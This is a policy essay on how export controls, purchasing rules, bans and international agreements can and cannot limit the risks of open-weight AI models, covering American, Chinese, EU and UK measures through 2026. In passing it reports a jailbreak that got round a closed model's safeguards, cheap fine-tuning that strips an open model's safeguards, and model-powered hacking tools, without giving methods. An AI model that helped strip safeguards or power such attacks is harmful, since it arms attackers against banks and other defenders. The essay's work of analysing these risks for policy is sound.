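In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the clearest example, because every developer needs them and few companies make the best ones.

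On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Export controls already limited which chips these companies could buy, but they could still rent time on chips in other countries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and that the time between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. These forecasts came less than two weeks after the rule, so it is too early to know its effect.

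Chip limits also give Chinese developers a reason to publish the models they finish, since other companies can then run them. The limits could therefore slow the development of new Chinese models without making them less open.

Copies of a model are hard to find once it is public. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compares Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. Models are harder to trace than radios on phone masts, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn where it came from.

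Bans on models are even harder to enforce against criminals. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives the example of Xanthorox AI, a system for offensive hacking that appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 and runs on private computers. A government ban on a model was unlikely to deter Xanthorox's users.

### American policy in 2024 and 2025

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. Like Kapoor and colleagues, the agency asked how much risk these models added beyond that of closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It therefore proposed that officials collect evidence, test models and be ready to act.

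The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American attempt to control the export of model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted all published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one, so the threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved.

Under the rule, an American company needed a licence to send the weights of a powerful model to one foreign partner, but not to publish them for everyone. The rule could slow theft or private transfers, but it did not restrict publication, the most complete way of exporting a model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

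In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan went further and encouraged open-weight models. It argued that they help start-ups, researchers and businesses with sensitive data, and that American models could become global standards. By then, R1 had shown that Chinese models might become the standards if American ones did not. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models.

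### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government's strongest intervention against a particular model concerned a closed one. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 became public, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, describes the letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

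The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Khawam explains that the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The US government's letter ordering the suspension of access to Fable 5 did not explain the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials apparently knew of a way to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique helped find a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without such a technique.

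About two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Anthropic also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

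#### The case for weights that nobody can withdraw

The suspension strengthened one argument for open weights. A business in Paris or Tokyo that had built its work around Fable 5 lost the model overnight because of a foreign government's decision, which neither the business nor Anthropic could prevent. With a downloaded model, the business could have continued as before.

But it would have had to accept a weaker model. GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight model, came out four days after the order and was about six months behind closed models. Customers could also switch to Anthropic's other models or another company's service. The episode was therefore a good reason to keep a downloaded model as a fallback, but a weaker reason to use one for everything.

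The government's order to close the service was not a good reason to publish the weights of Fable 5 itself. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, closing the service would have been the quickest way to limit the harm. The government could also reverse the order, and it did. Publishing the weights would have protected customers from a mistaken order, but it would also have made a justified order useless.

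The order may still have helped open-weight developers. TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI also scaled back the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. Foreign customers now had reason to doubt that any American frontier model would stay available. The government could not similarly withdraw a Chinese model that those customers had already downloaded.

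### The dispute over Chinese models

Two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that the launch had revived efforts inside the government to restrict Chinese models. In 2025, officials had considered four measures:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations named on it.
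- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber director could publish a warning about Chinese models.
- An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had stopped all four. In June 2026, the administration also held back an interagency panel's decision to blacklist DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies. It wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

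Adding a laboratory to the Entity List makes it harder for the laboratory to buy American technology and may deter large customers, but it does not remove the laboratory's weights from the internet. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, yet Hugging Face, an American company, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion. This casts doubt on an Axios report that a listing would effectively cut off American access to a laboratory's models without a licence.

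#### Arguments for restrictions

One argument for restrictions is that the models contain stolen work. After the president's adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable, administration officials distinguished between two kinds of distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that they accepted distillation used to make smaller, cheaper models but treated large-scale, covert copying of a competitor as theft. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

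In September, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). If the accusation is right, restrictions on these companies' models could reduce what they gain from the extraction. For example, American cloud companies might have to stop offering Kimi K3, and Moonshot would lose the share of their revenue it was seeking. Restrictions would affect Z.ai and DeepSeek less, because their MIT licences already let American hosts use many of their models without paying.

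The House committees also warn that Chinese developers sell below cost with state support, and may raise prices or limit access once American businesses depend on them. The committees' investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The comparison with Huawei is weaker here than for tracing copies, because a customer can keep running downloaded weights even if the developer raises its prices or closes. The customer still depends on the developer for better versions, but can switch to another model.

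Misuse is the most serious concern. The committees write that anyone can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. This is stronger evidence of danger than a laboratory test. But an American ban would not have stopped an attack in South Korea by someone already breaking the law.

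The committees add that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to trail by a safe six months in cybersecurity. The measurements don't fully support this. Epoch AI still placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October, though it was closer on building attacks. Even a six-month lag is not safe for organisations that patch slowly.

#### Arguments against a ban

Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because companies can run the weights on private computers. Large companies would probably comply anyway to protect their reputations and contracts, but attackers would not. In cybersecurity, a ban would therefore take models away from defenders, such as Hugging Face's security team, but not from the attackers the government fears most.

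David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, opposed a ban for a different reason, accusing the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. A source told Axios that such laboratories or their allies proposed a ban to the administration every three to five months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had not taken part in any conversation with officials about banning Chinese open models.

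Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a public letter defending open weights, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). By the time Lawfare described the campaign, more than 230 other companies and organisations had joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Commercial interests explain much of this division. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and a ban on open-weight models would remove some of the cheapest competitors to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

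Customers also have an interest. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). In July, customers who gave up Chinese models had few American alternatives of similar price and ability. Amazon's Ergo has since made the choice easier, though it still trails the best Chinese model on general tests.

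Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every model, whatever its origin, to pass safety tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before it can enter the American market. This is fairer than a ban by nationality and would reward a developer that filtered its training data or delayed a dangerous release. It would work best on a company such as Moonshot, which wants revenue from American hosts. A developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in the United States would lose much less by skipping the tests.

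#### What Congress proposed

By mid-October 2026, the administration had not put the main open-weight developers accused of distillation on the Entity List as a group or banned their models from the commercial market. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes two narrower proposals, neither of which had become law:

- The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", including software built on them. It makes exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.
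- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models linked to ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, and models substantially derived from them.

Governments can usually enforce purchasing rules more easily than general bans, because they can demand information from a supplier before signing a contract. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a Chinese model. The Senate's definition of a derived model includes distillation, so it would probably cover one of DeepSeek's small R1 models, which is Meta's Llama, an American model, trained on R1's answers. Many derived models on Hugging Face are built on Chinese models, and a supplier may not know whether its own software contains one.

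Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House committees made twelve recommendations. They want suppliers to provide an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They also recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative. An American alternative would reduce dependence on China but not misuse, since an attacker can download an American model just as easily.

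Zhou also reports that Anthropic said in October that new defences had cut the reasoning text others could extract from its models by 90% to 99%. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. Sacks suggested that such defences reduce the need for the government to act against open models. They may slow future copying if other providers adopt them, but they don't affect models that developers have already trained.

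### Voluntary testing leaves open models out

After the Fable dispute, the White House drew up a framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than competition from Chinese models.

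As a result, models that developers can still correct after release get more official attention beforehand than models they cannot correct. Review before publication is most valuable for an open-weight model, because it is the last chance to withhold the weights. The framework's supporters can answer that it depends on cooperation, which Chinese laboratories have little reason to offer, but that does not explain why Amazon or Meta should not submit an open-weight model voluntarily.

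Officials can test downloadable models without an agreement with the developer, as they did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. They can use the results to warn defenders, but neither institute could have ordered Moonshot to keep Kimi K3's weights private.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six American companies signed a separate accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which both publish model weights. Better internal controls could improve their release decisions, but the Chinese developers that lead the open-weight field are not part of the accord.

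### China supports openness and control

China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, but he warns against reading this as unconditional support. In a speech on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source, but also for security, controllability and better measures against loss of control. Chinese officials have long treated development and security as equal goals, even when the two conflict.

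Open release has spread Chinese technology around the world. Webster considers what could make officials give this up:

- Political dissent is an unlikely reason. The government already watches the platforms on which dissidents would have to organise, and developers train some political censorship into the weights.
- A cyberattack on China, or one elsewhere that people blamed on a Chinese model, could be enough. But China was already vulnerable to foreign intelligence services, so a better model may not change officials' view of the threat very much.
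- A demonstration that a model could help make a new pathogen could also prompt action. Officials might then require developers to filter training data instead of forbidding publication.

Webster also thinks Chinese officials may count on American laboratories to encounter any new danger first. If Chinese models are six months behind, Beijing has some time to learn from an American accident and block a similar release. This plan fails if an accident goes unnoticed for six months, or if the lag shrinks. It also offers little protection against misuse that becomes common only after a model is free to download.

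In his 17 August article, he asked whether Chinese officials would accept the spread of a model as capable as Mythos. Eleven days later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, whose skill at building attacks was close to that of Mythos Preview. The government evidently allowed the release, which suggests that any threshold officials have for intervening lies above GLM-5.3's ability.

Officials appear to be looking for such a threshold. In early July, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The options went as far as barring public release. China may introduce different rules for different levels of risk, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

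In October, China proposed export controls on AI technology. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The exemption is realistic, since nobody can recall published weights. The licensing could matter more, because it might let officials examine a powerful model before its developer publishes it. Its effect will depend on whether officials treat publication as an export and how often they refuse a licence.

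### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives open-source models a partial exemption. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt if it publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

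Under the European Commission's guidelines, an open-weight model can qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions only if its licence doesn't demand separate commercial terms for some uses. The MIT licence meets this condition, but Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't, because it requires large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot.

A developer loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk". It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate uses six calculations per active weight per token:

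training calculations = 6 × active weights × training tokens

DeepSeek V3 has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was also below the threshold and GPT-5 was well above it, although the two models were similarly capable. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens.

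The threshold therefore favours efficient developers and can exclude a model that is nearly as capable as one it covers. The Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities or number of users, which could correct the worst mistakes, but it would have to do so before the weights are published to have much effect. The Act lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but once the weights are published, the developer can do so only for its own service.

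### The United Kingdom

Britain has no law specific to open-weight models and has relied on testing. In June 2026, AISI's Andrew Strait said open-source models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems in hacking. Figueiredo adds in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026) that financial regulators were asking for more information about frontier models while more financial companies gained access to Mythos.

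A bank or hospital can use AISI's work to judge how soon it needs to prepare. A developer can also use it to find a danger it had missed, if it is willing to wait before releasing the model. The institute has no legal power to stop a release, and such a power would cover few of the leading open-weight developers, most of which are in China or the United States.

### What each policy assumes about substitutes

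| Policy | Assumption |
|---|---|
| NTIA advice, 2024 | Closed models and older tools already make many of the same harms possible |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | A closed model needs no export control once a more powerful one is public |
| Order on Fable 5, June 2026 | Foreign users cannot easily get the same help elsewhere |
| Bans on Chinese models | American customers have good enough alternatives |
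| Chip rule, November 2026 | Chinese developers cannot easily replace American chips |
| China's support for openness | American laboratories will discover new dangers first |
| EU duties for systemic risk | None, because the duties do not depend on rivals' releases |

NTIA's assumption was reasonable in 2024 but is now weaker for hacking. GLM-5.3 can turn a public fix for Firefox into a working attack, which older tools could not do without an expert. The Diffusion Rule compared models by their overall power, but a closed model can be less powerful overall than the best public one and still be better at a dangerous task.

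If Anthropic is right that other public models could find the same flaws, the known demonstration did not justify the order on Fable 5 by the order's own test. The order may have been better justified by abilities that the demonstration did not include, but the government never described any.

The EU's duties, like a company's fixed red line, do not weaken when a rival publishes a stronger model. They may therefore require a developer to spend months reducing a risk that people can already create by downloading another model.

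### What one country can achieve alone

A country can delay the spread of an AI ability only if its own developers are ahead. The United States can do this because its companies' closed models lead open-weight models by about three months in general ability and by longer in some kinds of hacking. That lead would disappear if the companies published their best models.

Restricting American open-weight models would achieve much less. The best of them, Ergo, trails the best Chinese model on general tests, so restricting it would not lower the best score among downloadable models on those tests. American customers would also lose their main alternative to Chinese models. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China.

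China has more influence over what people can download. If its developers stopped publishing new models, the lag could eventually grow from about three months to about six, which is how far behind Ergo is. It might grow further, because American developers also learn from Chinese papers. Existing Chinese models would remain available, and companies elsewhere might publish more to attract the users China had given up.

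### What an agreement could achieve

An agreement to delay publication would have to include almost every developer able to publish a frontier-class model. Suppose there are five, and each has a 50% chance of publishing a model with a certain dangerous ability within a year. The chance that none of them does so is about 3%. If four promise to wait and do, that chance rises to 50%, because the fifth is still free to publish. If all five join and each is 95% likely to comply, the chance is about 77%.

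Publication is easy to detect, so such an agreement is simpler to check than a ban on secret development. But a single violation makes the ability permanently available, and a later penalty cannot undo it. An agreement would therefore have to give developers a reason to comply before a release, such as access to foreign markets or chips.

Even a temporary agreement could help defenders. If the window is six months and defenders need 4.8 months on average, Commey's formula gives them a 50% chance of finishing first when attackers wait an average of six months for a substitute. Doubling that average wait to a year would raise the chance to 59%. The gain is modest, so governments would also have to pay for faster repairs.

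Politics makes a broad agreement unlikely soon. China's commerce ministry firmly opposes American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In July, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The organization's promises to developing countries depend partly on sharing technology. The American and Chinese governments both see open-weight models as a way to gain influence, and neither will want to give them up if it expects the other to cheat.

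A narrower agreement on biological risks is more promising, since a pathogen can spread to the country that released the model. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, argues that this shared danger could lead states to cooperate on open-source models even while they compete in other areas. It also warns against relying on the Biological Weapons Convention, which has few resources and whose past violations have gone unpunished. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe?* suggests linking AI safety institutes with expert bodies such as the scientific board that advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. These experts could help set the level of ability at which a model needs more safeguards before release.

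Such an agreement could still allow open release. Governments could require developers to filter dangerous biology from the training data and test whether cheap fine-tuning restores that knowledge, then let them publish the weights. Chinese developers could keep the commercial benefits of openness, and American officials could download the model to check the result.
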